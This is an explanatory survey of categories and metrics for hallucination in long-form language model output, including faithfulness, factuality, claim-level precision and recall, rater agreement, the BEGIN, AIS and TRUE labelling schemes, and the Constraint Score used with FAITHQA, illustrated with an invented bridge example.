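# Categories and metrics for hallucination in long-form language model output

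## What a long answer is checked against

People now use large language models to write explanations, summaries and whole research reports as well as short replies. The output usually reads fluently, even where it is wrong. Researchers call many of these errors hallucinations. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines hallucination as generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", a definition that later work often repeats.

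That definition applies only when somebody has provided a source. Often nobody has, and the reader wants to know whether the answer is true. In other cases the answer agrees with its source but is about something the user didn't ask. Before labelling errors, an evaluator therefore has to choose what the answer should agree with, and that choice affects which errors they find in the text.

### An invented example

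The bridge below is invented, and so are the five answers. The source is a short passage:

> The Orrin Bridge opened in 1931 and carries two road lanes. It was closed from March to October 2019 after inspectors found corrosion in its cables.

The query is what the user asked, including every condition in the request. An example is "Why was the bridge closed in 2019, and for how long?"

- Answer A: It opened in 1931 and carries two lanes.
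- Answer B: Inspectors found corrosion in the cables. Corrosion of iron is oxidation. Steel is an alloy of iron and carbon.
- Answer C: It was closed for three months because of corrosion.
- Answer D: Bridges are sometimes closed to keep people safe.
- Answer E: It was closed from March to October 2019 for cable corrosion, and the repair cost 4 million.

Long-form answers run to several sentences or more and make many separate statements. Most real ones are far longer than these, but short ones are easier to check by hand. We assume that the source is accurate and that no other record of the bridge exists.

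### Four checks

An answer is unresponsive if it leaves all or part of the query unaddressed, even if everything it says is true. Answer A is accurate but doesn't help someone who wants to know about the closure. Answer B is partly unresponsive because it never gives the duration. *Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Brunello, 2026) treats following instructions and being correct as separate checks. In its example, a model is asked to translate the question "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish and fails the task by replying that the capital is Paris, even though that is true.

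The next two checks, faithfulness and factuality, concern content. An answer is faithful if it agrees with the supplied source, whether or not the source is true. It is factual if it agrees with the world, whether or not a supplied source contains the fact. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) imagine a user who supplies a document placing the 2024 Summer Olympics in Cape Town and asks where, according to the document, the games took place. The answer "Paris" would be factual but unfaithful, while "Cape Town" would be faithful but false. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) objects that the usual split counts any factually correct output as faithful. Ji and colleagues' definitions don't do this, but a test that checks answers only against the world will miss the difference between faithfulness and factuality.

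The wording of the question settles which check applies in the Olympics case, but it does not always do so. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) describe a model that receives a passage giving Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. They suggest that a summarization researcher might mark this as an error, while a researcher who works on open-domain questions might not. They propose that every evaluation state its reference and its "conflict policy", a rule for which information prevails when two pieces disagree.

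The last check compares an answer with its own earlier sentences. In Brunello's example, a model correctly calculates that a man has three apples left, then continues as though he had six. Similarly, if answer E later mentioned "the 6 million repair", it would contradict its earlier figure. The source gives no cost, so it cannot show which figure is wrong. *OnionEval* (2025) associates such conflicts with longer interactions, where a model loses track of what came before.

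Published schemes do not always keep these checks apart. *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) lists three kinds of conflict: with the user's input, with earlier text and with world knowledge. "Input" can mean the query or the source. The labelling prompt in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) defines an input conflict as content that differs from the source, then adds in brackets that the model does not answer the question. Answer A, which is accurate but beside the point, could therefore get the same label as answer C, which addresses the question but is wrong.

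| Answer | Against the query | Against the source | Against the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Neither part answered | 2 claims supported | 2 true |
| B | Reason given, duration missing | 1 supported, 2 undetermined | 3 true |
| C | Both parts addressed | 1 supported, 1 contradicted | 1 true, 1 false |
| D | Neither part answered | 1 undetermined | 1 true |
| E | Both parts addressed | 2 supported, 1 undetermined | 2 true, 1 unknown |

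None of the five contradicts itself.

### Claims and evidence

The table counts claims. A claim is one statement in an answer that a rater can check by itself, and answer E makes three: the dates of the closure, its reason and the cost of the repair. The evidence is whatever text or facts the rater checks it against, from a supplied source or from a search. A claim is supported if it follows from the evidence, contradicted if it conflicts with the evidence, and undetermined if it does neither. (Classifiers called entailment models can assign these relations automatically.)

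How much inference "follows from" allows depends on the guidelines. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) had specialists check research reports written by AI systems, and accepted an inference only if it was transparent and logically valid and no equally credible source contradicted the sentence. Their middle label, "inconclusive", covers claims for which evidence is missing or conflicts without a clear resolution.

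Researchers disagree about whether an undetermined claim counts as a hallucination. Liu and colleagues count an answer as hallucinated only if at least one of its claims is false, and they say a claim that nobody can evaluate should stay marked as unknown. *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting* (2026) counts both unsupported and contradicted claims in its hallucination rate. The repair cost in Answer E is a hallucination only under the second rule.

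Counting unverifiable claims as errors can raise the reported hallucination rate considerably. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) reports labels for 85,022 claims from groups of interacting models: 77,293 supported, 5,540 hallucinated and 2,189 unverifiable. The hallucination rate is 6.5% if only the hallucinated claims count as errors, and 9.1% if the unverifiable ones do too.

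### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

An older pair of terms, intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination, sorts unfaithful content by where it came from. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) took 500 BBC news articles, each with one-sentence summaries by a journalist and by four neural systems of the time, and asked three trained raters to mark every unfaithful span. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the document. For example, one system's summary of an article on the London mayoral race wrongly called the Labour politician Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor". An extrinsic hallucination adds something that a reader could not infer from the document, such as the year 2016, which appeared in the journalist's summary of the same article but not in the article itself.

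Ji and colleagues restated the pair in the wording that Brunello and others still use: intrinsic output contradicts the source, and extrinsic output cannot be verified from it. For the Orrin Bridge answers the two versions agree. Answer C's "three months" is intrinsic, and answer E's repair cost is extrinsic. They part over a claim such as "the corroded cables dated from 1931". That recombines details from the source, so it fits Maynez and colleagues' description of intrinsic; but the source does not rule it out, so on Ji and colleagues' wording it is extrinsic. (Bang and colleagues later tied "extrinsic" to the model's training data, which is a different test again.)

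Neither term indicates whether the content is true. All three raters agreed on at least one extrinsic word in 73.1% of the journalists' own summaries, presumably because journalists add background that they know to be correct. Maynez and colleagues call content that is true but absent from the document a factual hallucination, and the chemistry in answer B is an example. However, over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations from the systems they tested were erroneous. Those systems and their error rates are long out of date, but the distinction is still in use.

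### Why length matters

Unlike many short replies, longer text is rarely entirely right or entirely wrong. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that sentences from that year's ChatGPT contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. According to Huang and colleagues, a modern research report can contain hundreds of checkable claims.

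If each claim in an answer has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, an answer with three claims is free of error 86% of the time, and one with sixty claims about 5% of the time. The yes-or-no label "contains a hallucination" would therefore apply to nearly every long answer, good or bad. Independence is a simplification, though perhaps a mild one. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found a correlation of only about 0.1 between errors in neighbouring claims, and no significant correlation between errors in claims further apart.

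Accuracy also falls as answers get longer. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for biographies of different lengths. About 94.5% of the claims were supported at 100 words and 90.5% at 500. For descriptions of things such as viruses, the drop was smaller, from 98.1% to 96.9%. Their experiments suggested that accuracy fell more because the model ran out of facts it could reliably reproduce than because early mistakes led to later ones. A comparison between two models is therefore suspect if one writes much longer answers.

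Splitting an answer into claims introduces mistakes, so Huang and colleagues label whole sentences instead. One contradicted claim makes the entire sentence contradictory. Answer C would get that label, which would hide the fact that it gives the correct reason for the closure. More information is lost when an answer fails in several ways. An answer that joined A, C and the last part of E would be partly irrelevant, partly wrong and partly unverifiable, and readers couldn't tell from a single label which part to distrust.

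### Precision, recall and F1

Counting claims gives a score in place of a label. Factual precision is the share of an answer's checked claims that are supported. Recall is the share of the facts a complete answer needs that the answer actually contains. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which comes out low whenever either one is low. The bridge query needs two facts, the reason and the duration. With the source as evidence, the scores are:

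| Answer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2/2 = 1.00 | 0/2 = 0.00 | 0.00 |
| B | 1/3 = 0.33 | 1/2 = 0.50 | 0.40 |
| C | 1/2 = 0.50 | 1/2 = 0.50 | 0.50 |
| D | 0/1 = 0.00 | 0/2 = 0.00 | 0.00 (by convention) |
| E | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/2 = 1.00 | 0.80 |

Precision alone ranks the useless answer A first. Min and colleagues acknowledged that a model can raise its score on their measure by writing fewer facts. Even so, *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) notes that most work on long answers has measured precision. Only a smaller body of work has addressed recall. Precision also depends on the evidence used to check the answers. When they are checked against the world, answer B's precision rises from 0.33 to 1.00 and answer D's from zero to 1.00. Against the original evidence, answer C outscores answer B, although C contains the only outright falsehood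 of the five, because precision penalizes a harmless sentence about steel as much as a wrong duration.

Measuring recall requires deciding what a complete answer contains. The forensic study uses a fixed list of authorized facts and counts how many of them a report recovers. *FactCorrector* (2026) instead divides the number of supported claims by a target number K and caps the result at 1. Because this method counts supported claims without checking which facts they cover, answer A has a recall of 1 and an F1 of 1 when K is 2, even though it answers neither half of the question.

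### How far raters agree

All these figures depend on labels, and people do not always assign the same ones. Inter-rater agreement measures how far their labels match beyond chance. For two raters, the usual statistic is Cohen's kappa, (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement), where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Two raters check the eleven claims in the five bridge answers. The first checks them strictly against the source and marks six as supported and five as not. The second does the same but also accepts the two textbook statements in answer B because she knows they are true, so she marks eight as supported and three as not. They agree on nine of the eleven claims, a rate of 0.82. By chance they would agree at a rate of (6/11 × 8/11) + (5/11 × 3/11), or 0.52. Kappa is therefore (0.82 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52), or about 0.62. The disagreement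 came from the second rater using factuality as well as faithfulness to judge the claims, not from carelessness by either rater.

Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to more than two raters. Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreement instead, as 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement), and can be used with missing labels and ordered scales. Maynez and colleagues' three raters reached a Fleiss's kappa of 0.67 to 0.73 when labeling words as faithful, intrinsic or extrinsic, and 0.88 to 0.91 when judging whether a summary was true. Zhao and colleagues' three raters reached 0.77 on single facts from biographies.

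High agreement does not make the labels correct. Huang and colleagues asked doctoral-level specialists to check claims from reports in their own fields, and hid claims with known answers among them. The specialists labelled only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Four in five of these claims contained a planted error, so a rater who rejected every claim would have been more accurate. After three further rounds, in which the specialists reviewed verdicts and reasoning from AI checkers, their accuracy rose to 90.9%. In the pilot study, second raters from a slightly different specialty tended to defer to the first, which can raise agreement without making the labels more accurate.

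## A rating scheme that separates the failures, and why it was simplified

Unlike factual precision, labels can distinguish a wrong duration from a harmless sentence about steel, if raters can apply them. An early attempt at such labels was BEGIN (Benchmark for Evaluation of Grounded INteraction), which Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues introduced in *Evaluating Groundedness in Dialogue Systems* (2021) and revised in *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* (2022).

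The first version contains replies from two dialogue systems, one built on GPT-2 and the other on T5, both tiny by present standards. Both were trained on Wizard of Wikipedia, a collection of conversations in which one person sees passages from Wikipedia and tells a partner about them. The system receives a passage and the partner's last remark, and writes the next reply. These replies are much shorter than long-form answers and the systems are obsolete, so their error rates are only of historical interest. But the researchers later replaced a fine set of labels with a coarser one, and the reasons for the change apply to longer answers too.

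### Splitting "neutral" into three

Entailment models use the labels entailment, contradiction and neutral for supported, contradicted and undetermined claims. "Neutral" covers a lot. An invented repair cost, a remark about another subject and "I don't know" are all neutral to the passage about the Orrin Bridge. The 2021 version of BEGIN kept entailment and contradiction as labels and split neutral into three:

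- **Hallucination:** the reply is relevant to the evidence but not fully supported by it.
- **Off-topic:** the reply is about something outside the evidence altogether.
- **Generic:** the reply is vague enough to fit a great many conversations.

The generic label exists because people often make generic remarks, which are usually harmless. Dziri and colleagues argue that a system should admit ignorance rather than make something up, so an evaluation shouldn't penalize both equally.

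Raters also judged a sixth type, the uncooperative reply, which follows from the evidence but doesn't fit the conversation. The classifiers in the study did not have to predict it.

### From ratings to one label

Raters answered a series of questions about each sentence of a reply. Dziri and colleagues then applied cut-offs to the ratings and assigned one label by working through the possibilities in a fixed order:

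1. A generic or off-topic sentence gets that label.
2. Otherwise, a sentence that the evidence does not fully support is a hallucination.
3. Otherwise, a sentence that conflicts with the evidence is a contradiction.
4. Otherwise, the label is entailment.

(The appendix with this rule cites question 2 for personal content, but it is question 3 that asks about it.)

Answer A gets the label entailment because both of its claims follow from the source. It ignores the question, which would have made it uncooperative, but none of the five labels covers that failure. In Answer B, the sentence about the corroded cables is entailment and the two about chemistry are off-topic. A rater who thought that "Corrosion of iron is oxidation" was still about the bridge's problem would label that sentence a hallucination instead. Answer D is generic. Answer E is a hallucination because of the repair cost, although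 it answers both halves of the question.

Answer C gets the same label as answer E, even though its "three months" conflicts with the source. A sentence that conflicts with the evidence is also not fully supported by it, and step 2 comes before step 3. If raters were perfectly consistent, no sentence would be labelled a contradiction, and the few that were presumably got the label because of the cut-offs. This may partly explain why contradictions made up only 0.6% of the benchmark, compared with 33.6% for entailment, 32.2% for hallucination, 27.5% for generic replies and 6.1% for off-topic ones.

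The order also hides some unsupported content. Dziri and colleagues estimated that 78% of the generic replies and 71% of the off-topic ones may also contain hallucinated information. If all of those replies did, the true share with hallucinated content would be about 58%, not 32%. For example, "Not sure, but I love driving over it" is vague, but it is also a personal claim that no passage about the bridge could support. Specificity and support are separate properties of a sentence, and a single label can record only one of them.

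Agreement between raters was modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.41. The best automatic classifier chose the right one of the five labels for 46.5% of replies, compared with about 75% for humans. Answering "entailment" every time would have scored about 34%, so the best classifier closed less than a third of the gap between that baseline and human performance. Since humans also missed the agreed label about a quarter of the time, some of a classifier's "errors" are probably disagreements about where one label ends and the next begins.

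### Can the reply be checked at all?

Two of the researchers behind BEGIN also worked on a more formal test of support, Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), published in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). A statement passes if an ordinary reader would accept it with "According to the source" in front.

A rater has to know what a statement means before applying that test. In one example, a user asks about George Harrison's first solo album and then how old he was when it came out. The reply, "he was 25 years old", makes sense only in light of the earlier turns, so the rater has to check the expanded claim that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* was released. But if the reply is "the band was The Beatles", the rater can't tell which band the system means, so there is no definite claim to check.

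AIS therefore has two stages. In the first, raters see the reply and the conversation but not the source, and decide whether they can understand all of the information in the reply. They go on to the second stage only if they can. There they see the source and decide whether it supports everything in the reply. The first stage hides the source because readers who can see it tend to fill in what the system left out.

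The first stage removed a lot of text in some settings. On QReCC, a set of conversational questions, four of the six T5 systems gave interpretable answers less than 60% of the time. Two of those four were never given the document with the answer, and only 22% to 25% of their interpretable answers were fully supported. For systems trained on the task and given the document, at least 98% of answers were interpretable, and about 87% of those were fully supported.

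Raters agreed fairly well on support, with alphas from 0.69 to 0.79 across four datasets. Agreement on interpretability varied more, from 0.46 to 0.91, and was lowest for news summaries, which were much longer than the other outputs. Two authors also rated 50 of those summaries. On interpretability, the paid raters agreed with them no better than chance (an alpha of −0.04), mostly because the paid raters were more lenient towards vague wording. This problem could also affect ratings of long-form answers, which offer many more chances for an unclear "it" or "this".

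Rashkin and colleagues left relevance out so that a low score would mean only one thing. Answer A passes both stages. Answer D is easy to understand but fails the second stage, because the passage contains nothing about why bridges in general close.

### Three labels in place of five

The 2022 version of BEGIN adopted a similar definition of support and reduced the labels to three: fully attributable, not attributable and generic. "Not attributable" covers hallucination, contradiction and off-topic content. Dziri and colleagues had tried to separate these three in a pilot study but found the boundaries hard to define and annotate.

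They dropped the interpretability check on the grounds that more than 90% of the conversational replies in the AIS study had passed it. Most systems did exceed 90% on Wizard of Wikipedia, but the weaker ones on QReCC did not.

The new benchmark has about 12,000 replies, each labelled by majority vote among three raters. Alpha rose to 0.7. Merging labels was bound to remove some disagreement, since two raters who split over whether a sentence about oxidation is off-topic or hallucinated now agree that it is not attributable. But the new benchmark also covered four systems instead of two, and three collections of conversations instead of one. Raters judged whole replies instead of single sentences, and they picked one of three descriptions instead of answering a series of questions. The two alphas therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from having fewer labels.

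The share of each label also changed. In the new data, 23.5% of replies were fully attributable, 70.1% were not attributable and 6.4% were generic. In the old data, the three categories later merged into "not attributable" made up about 39% of sentences, and generic sentences made up 27.5%. Judging whole replies instead of single sentences probably explains part of this change. A vague opening sentence used to be labelled generic on its own, but now one unsupported statement after it makes the whole reply not attributable.

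### Automatic scores on the three labels

Dziri and colleagues built the benchmark to test automatic measures, and the simplest of these compare words. Word-overlap F1 uses the formula for F1 given earlier, with shared words in place of supported claims. For the bridge answers, counted against the source passage, it gives:

| Answer | Words | Words shared with the source | Overlap F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
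| A | 8 | 8 | 0.47 |
| B | 19 | 7 | 0.31 |
| C | 9 | 4 | 0.23 |
| D | 8 | 2 | 0.12 |
| E | 17 | 11 | 0.51 |

Answer E, which invents a cost, scores higher than answer A, in which everything is supported. Answer D scores lowest, below answer C, which gets the duration wrong. A correct answer worded differently, "Rusty cables shut it in 2019", would score 0.25, half as much as E.

The same patterns appeared in BEGIN. Fully attributable replies had the highest median scores, but generic replies scored below unsupported ones, both on measures of word overlap and on measures that compare meaning through a neural network, such as BERTScore. A system that should prefer "I'm not sure" to an invention needs the opposite ranking. Copying also raised scores on all the measures. On average, unsupported replies that reused long stretches of the passage outscored supported replies that paraphrased it.

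The Q² measure was less affected by this. It generates questions from the reply, answers them from the source and compares those answers with the ones in the reply. It still separated supported from unsupported replies when the wording was new, but it could not distinguish generic replies from unsupported ones, presumably because there is little to ask about in a vague reply.

Similarity scores were even worse at separating supported replies from unsupported ones when the evidence was longer. Evidence averages 27 words in Wizard of Wikipedia, 215 in CMU-DoG and 271 in TopicalChat. In the last two, supported and unsupported replies received nearly the same scores.

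Classifiers trained to choose among the three labels also did poorly, and none exceeded 46% F1, averaged over the labels. The best was trained on about 8,000 examples that the researchers made. They created unsupported replies by negating correct ones, by taking a reply from another conversation on the same broad topic, or by swapping names or verbs in a passage and having GPT-2 respond to the altered text. Like the simpler scores, the classifiers most often erred by labeling unsupported replies as supported when those replies shared many words with the evidence.

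But some of the weakness came from how the labels were matched. For entailment models trained on ordinary inference data, Dziri and colleagues mapped entailment to attributable, contradiction to not attributable, and neutral to generic. If such a model correctly labels answer E's repair cost "neutral", the mapping turns that into "generic", which counts as an error because the human label is "not attributable". Most unsupported statements are additions of this kind, so the mapping penalized models for labeling them as they had been trained to.

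### Two labels

The next simplification also removed the generic label. *TRUE* (Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022) converted 11 datasets from summarization, dialogue, fact-checking and paraphrasing to one format with two labels, consistent and inconsistent. It took 836 examples from BEGIN in the five-label format of 2021. It relabeled entailment as consistent and the other four labels as inconsistent, which left 33.7% of the BEGIN examples consistent.

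They argue for two labels because most existing datasets have no finer ones, and because a developer who wants to filter out bad outputs needs a yes or a no. They do not object to detailed schemes, but ask anyone who proposes one to explain how to convert its ratings to two labels.

The conversion fits poorly with Honovich and colleagues' own definition. They call a text consistent if all its factual information agrees with the source, and they don't count opinions and small talk as factual information. "I don't know about that" contains no factual information about the subject, so nothing in it can disagree with the source. But because BEGIN labels it generic, the conversion marks it as inconsistent, the same label it gives to invented facts.

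This choice affects which measures look good. Honovich and colleagues report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen consistent text scores higher than a randomly chosen inconsistent one, where 0.5 is guessing. On BEGIN, word-overlap F1 reached 0.864 and their entailment model 0.826. BEGIN was the only one of the 11 datasets on which simple word overlap passed 0.8. Averaged over nine datasets, the entailment model did better, with 0.815 against 0.638 for overlap. They found that supported and unsupported replies in BEGIN differ unusually widely in how much they overlap with the source. Generic replies probably contribute to that gap. Word overlap scores them lowest, which was wrong when they were meant to rank above inventions but is right once both count as inconsistent.

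Personal remarks caused the opposite error. One reply began "I've never heard of stamps" and then correctly defined the study of stamps, but the best measures marked it as inconsistent, apparently because of the opening. Honovich and colleagues examined 62 difficult dialogue replies by hand and found that 10 had been misjudged in this way.

More recent studies have mostly used the 2022 labels and left out the generic replies. In *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, as an LLM judge. Their prompt offers five options, including one for replies that go beyond the evidence (hallucination) and one for replies that disagree with it (contradiction), but the researchers later counted both as hallucinated. Agreement with the human labels, measured by an F1 weighted by how common each label is, was 0.84 on CMU-DoG, 0.77 on Wizard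 of Wikipedia and 0.71 on TopicalChat.

Kulkarni and colleagues looked at the output of some other measures in that study that had seemed to do well on CMU-DoG and TopicalChat, and found that these measures labelled every reply as hallucinated. Without the generic replies, about three quarters of the BEGIN data is unsupported, so a measure can be right about 75% of the time without using the evidence.

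*Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) also dropped the generic class and rescored the remaining 11,466 replies. An entailment model trained on MNLI, a standard collection of labelled sentence pairs, reached an AUROC of 0.890. MiniCheck, a model built for checking claims against documents, reached 0.883, BERTScore 0.799 and word overlap 0.766. In the 2022 paper, the same kind of MNLI model scored an F1 of only 36.4% on three labels. AUROC and F1 are not directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that much of the earlier failure came from using a model that detects support to identify vague replies as well.

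Success on short dialogue replies does not carry over to long answers. Ding and colleagues ran the same MNLI model on a set of long-form answers with long evidence, and its AUROC was 0.531, barely better than chance. The model did well on another set of long-form answers that had short quotations as evidence, so answer length alone cannot explain the poor result.

### The same questions in a different order

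Systems trained on human conversations may learn from them to make unsupported statements. *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022) therefore audited the human-written replies in the three collections that BEGIN uses. Two linguists labelled 200 replies from each collection, and crowd workers labelled another 4,000 from Wizard of Wikipedia.

The crowd workers' questions ran in the opposite direction to BEGIN's rule of 2021:

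1. Does the reply contain information that the evidence does not support? If so, what kind is it, and is there supported information as well?
2. If there is nothing unsupported, is the reply faithful or generic?
3. If it is faithful, does it cooperate with what the other person said?

Because the question about unsupported content comes first, a vague reply with an unsupported personal remark counts as a hallucination here, though it would have counted as generic under the 2021 rule. The second half of question 1 adds a label for partial hallucination, and question 3 adds a separate one for uncooperative replies. Contradictions and off-topic content have no separate labels.

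By this count, more than 60% of the human-written replies in each collection contained hallucinated content. In Wizard of Wikipedia, the linguists found 19.7% fully and 42.3% partly hallucinated, and the crowd workers put the total at 74.4%. Over half of the hallucinated content consisted of opinions, feelings and personal experiences, which are normal in conversation but which an encyclopedia cannot support. The AIS study had similarly found that only 15.6% of a sample of human replies from Wizard of Wikipedia were fully supported. A measure that compares a system's reply with a human one would therefore often reward unsupported content, and BEGIN compares replies with the evidence instead.

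With five labels, the linguists reached a Fleiss's kappa of 0.83 to 0.89 and the crowd workers reached 0.75. Both results are higher than the alpha for BEGIN's three labels. The statistics, raters and texts all differ, but having more labels clearly doesn't rule out good agreement. Dziri, Milton and colleagues asked raters simple yes-or-no questions and did not ask them to distinguish between hallucinated, contradictory and off-topic content, a distinction that had caused the trouble in the pilot.

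The five bridge answers come out differently under each scheme:

| Answer | BEGIN 2021 | BEGIN 2022 | Two labels | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Entailment | Fully attributable | Consistent | Uncooperative |
| B | 1 entailment, 2 off-topic | Not attributable | 1 consistent, 2 inconsistent | Partial hallucination |
| C | Hallucination | Not attributable | Inconsistent | Partial hallucination |
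| D | Generic | Generic | Inconsistent | Hallucination |
| E | Hallucination | Not attributable | Inconsistent | Partial hallucination |

No column separates answer C from answer E, even though one misstates the source and the other adds to it. Only the audit finds anything wrong with answer A. (Later measures of unresponsive answers test for this failure directly.)

The uncooperative label also mattered for the systems. Dziri, Milton and colleagues tested CTRL, a model trained to stay close to the evidence. On Wizard of Wikipedia, it hallucinated in 36% of its replies, compared with 62% for the humans, but 42% of its replies were uncooperative, compared with 8.5% for the humans. It often copied the passage regardless of what the other person had said. In one uncooperative exchange from the human data, someone who can't find a job asks "What do you do?" and gets a definition of marketing.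 Under the three labels of 2022, that reply would count as fully attributable.

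## Answers that ignore the query

Checks against evidence miss replies that ignore the request because these checks examine only the statements in the answer. The label "uncooperative" covers such replies but doesn't record which part of the request went unanswered. This matters more for longer requests, since an answer can meet five conditions but not a sixth.

### Conditions left out and conditions made up

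*Beyond Facts* (Hao, Yu and You, 2025) uses the term "intent hallucination" for cases where an answer omits or misinterprets part of the query, whether or not what it says is accurate.

In their example of omission, a user asks for three explorers from Spain who sailed around the world. GPT-4o lists Ferdinand Magellan and explains that he came from Portugal but sailed under the Spanish flag. Hao and colleagues treat the answer as accurate but count it as a failure because it drops the condition "from Spain". (Magellan also died before the voyage was over, so he is a doubtful answer to the rest of the question too.)

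Misinterpretation means responding to something that isn't in the query. For example, a user asks for a summary of an article but forgets to attach it, and the model writes a summary anyway. A fact-checker might still find every sentence of that summary true.

The formal definition covers both cases. C(q) is the set of conditions in query q. The model answers as if it had received a different set, Ĉ(q), in which some condition is missing or altered. The hallucination is the difference between this answer and the one C(q) would have produced. The two categories can overlap. If the model treats "from Spain" as "sailed for Spain", it has dropped one condition and invented another.

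### The Constraint Score

Nobody can observe Ĉ(q), so Hao and colleagues compare the answer with C(q) instead. They break the query into intent constraints, each a short statement of one thing the answer must do, and an LLM judge (GPT-4o by default) marks them one by one:

1. Check that the query includes everything the task needs. If an article is missing, stop and ask for it.
2. Identify the subject, action and context of the request.
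3. Write each condition as a constraint and rank it. Locations, times, subjects and actions are mandatory. Qualifiers and quantities are important. Anything else, including an exclusion such as "not born in Portugal", is optional.
4. Mark each constraint as satisfied or not.
5. Give each mandatory constraint a weight of 3, each important one 2 and each optional one 1, then calculate the score:

Constraint Score = 10 × (weight of satisfied constraints ÷ total weight)

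Hao and colleagues interpret 9 or more as strong adherence, 7 to 8 as partial, and anything lower as a major intent hallucination.

The bridge query was "Why was the bridge closed in 2019, and for how long?" One reasonable way to split it gives three mandatory constraints and one important one, because "how long" asks for a quantity:

| Constraint | Weight | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
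| Is about this bridge | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Concerns the 2019 closure | 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gives a reason | 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gives a duration | 2 | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Score** | | 2.7 | 8.2 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Answer A, which factual precision ranked first, satisfies 3 of the 11 points of weight, so it scores 10 × 3 ÷ 11, or 2.7. The scores depend on the split. If the judge treated "say how long" as an action, the duration would be mandatory and answer B would score 7.5.

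Answer C scores 10 even though its duration is wrong. The scoring prompt contains the query, the constraints and the answer, but has no place for a source, so the judge could object only if it remembered the true dates. That is impossible here because the bridge is invented. Even if the user had pasted the passage into the request, the prompt asks whether the response "addresses" each constraint, and "three months" does address "for how long". A stricter judge might mark that constraint as unsatisfied, but the score has no separate category for a wrong duration, so answer C would then score 8.2, the same as answer B, which gives no duration.

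Some constraints depend on facts. The judge can't tell whether an explorer satisfies "from Spain" without knowing where he came from. For list questions like this one, the score therefore measures both whether the answer addresses the query and whether it is true, and the judge has to assess its truth from memory.

The formula has a term for each condition in the query but none for content that the query didn't ask for, so adding such content doesn't lower an answer's score. The invented repair cost in answer E and the chemistry in answer B leave those answers' scores unchanged.

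Hao and colleagues chose the weights by intuition. They argue that the weights reflect importance and offset how often each kind of constraint occurs. But mandatory constraints are already the most common, at two to six per query, so giving them the highest weight increases their influence further. Exclusions add little to the score. Another query asks for three European explorers who sailed around the world before the 18th century and were not born in England or Portugal, and GPT-4o again offers Magellan. By the ranking rules, this query has about four mandatory constraints, two important ones and one optional one, the exclusion. An answer that fails only the exclusion earns 16 of 17 points and scores 9.4, or "strong adherence". Hao and colleagues also report a "Perfect" rate, the share of answers that score a full 10, and this answer would not count toward it.

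### FAITHQA

Hao and colleagues also built FAITHQA, a benchmark of 20,068 queries. GPT-4 wrote the queries, which an LLM judge and then human experts checked. About a quarter test omission, with 3,000 asking for lists of things that meet several conditions and 2,000 asking for stories or poems under rules such as exactly seven words per line. Queries with more than four constraints count as hard.

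The other 15,068 prompts test misinterpretation by removing something the task needs. In one task, the model has to use an article to judge how well a response answers a question, but the article, the question or the response is missing. In two others, it has to relate or summarize three articles but is given only two. A good answer points out what is missing and either asks for it or declines the task.

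To save money, they tested seven models on random samples of 150 queries per category and difficulty level. The results for four of the models show the percentage of perfect answers, followed by the average Constraint Score:

| Task | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List with conditions | 49%, 8.6 | 57%, 8.9 | 37%, 6.7 | 20%, 7.2 |
| Story | 38%, 8.0 | 29%, 7.6 | 34%, 7.6 | 8%, 5.9 |
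| Poem | 40%, 8.3 | 51%, 8.6 | 60%, 9.0 | 7%, 5.5 |
| Judge a response, one input missing | 9%, 5.7 | 7%, 4.8 | 29%, 5.9 | 23%, 4.5 |
| Relate three articles, one missing | 12%, 6.8 | 7%, 5.5 | 15%, 7.2 | 22%, 5.4 |
| Summarize three articles, one missing | 6%, 7.6 | 4%, 7.4 | 9%, 7.9 | 11%, 6.1 |

All seven models date from 2024 and none is a reasoning model, so the rates are of historical interest. They also don't support a ranking, since no two models' perfect rates differed statistically significantly across the six tasks.

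The two measures can rank models very differently. On the last two tasks, Mistral 7B had the highest perfect rate of all seven models and the lowest average score. GPT-4o averaged 7.6 on summaries, which counts as partial adherence, although only 6% of its answers were perfect. An answer that summarizes three articles, including one it invented, presumably still satisfies most of the constraints. It is also unclear what the score means here, because step 1, taken literally, should stop on every one of these queries and leave no constraints to score. The perfect rate is therefore more useful when material is missing.

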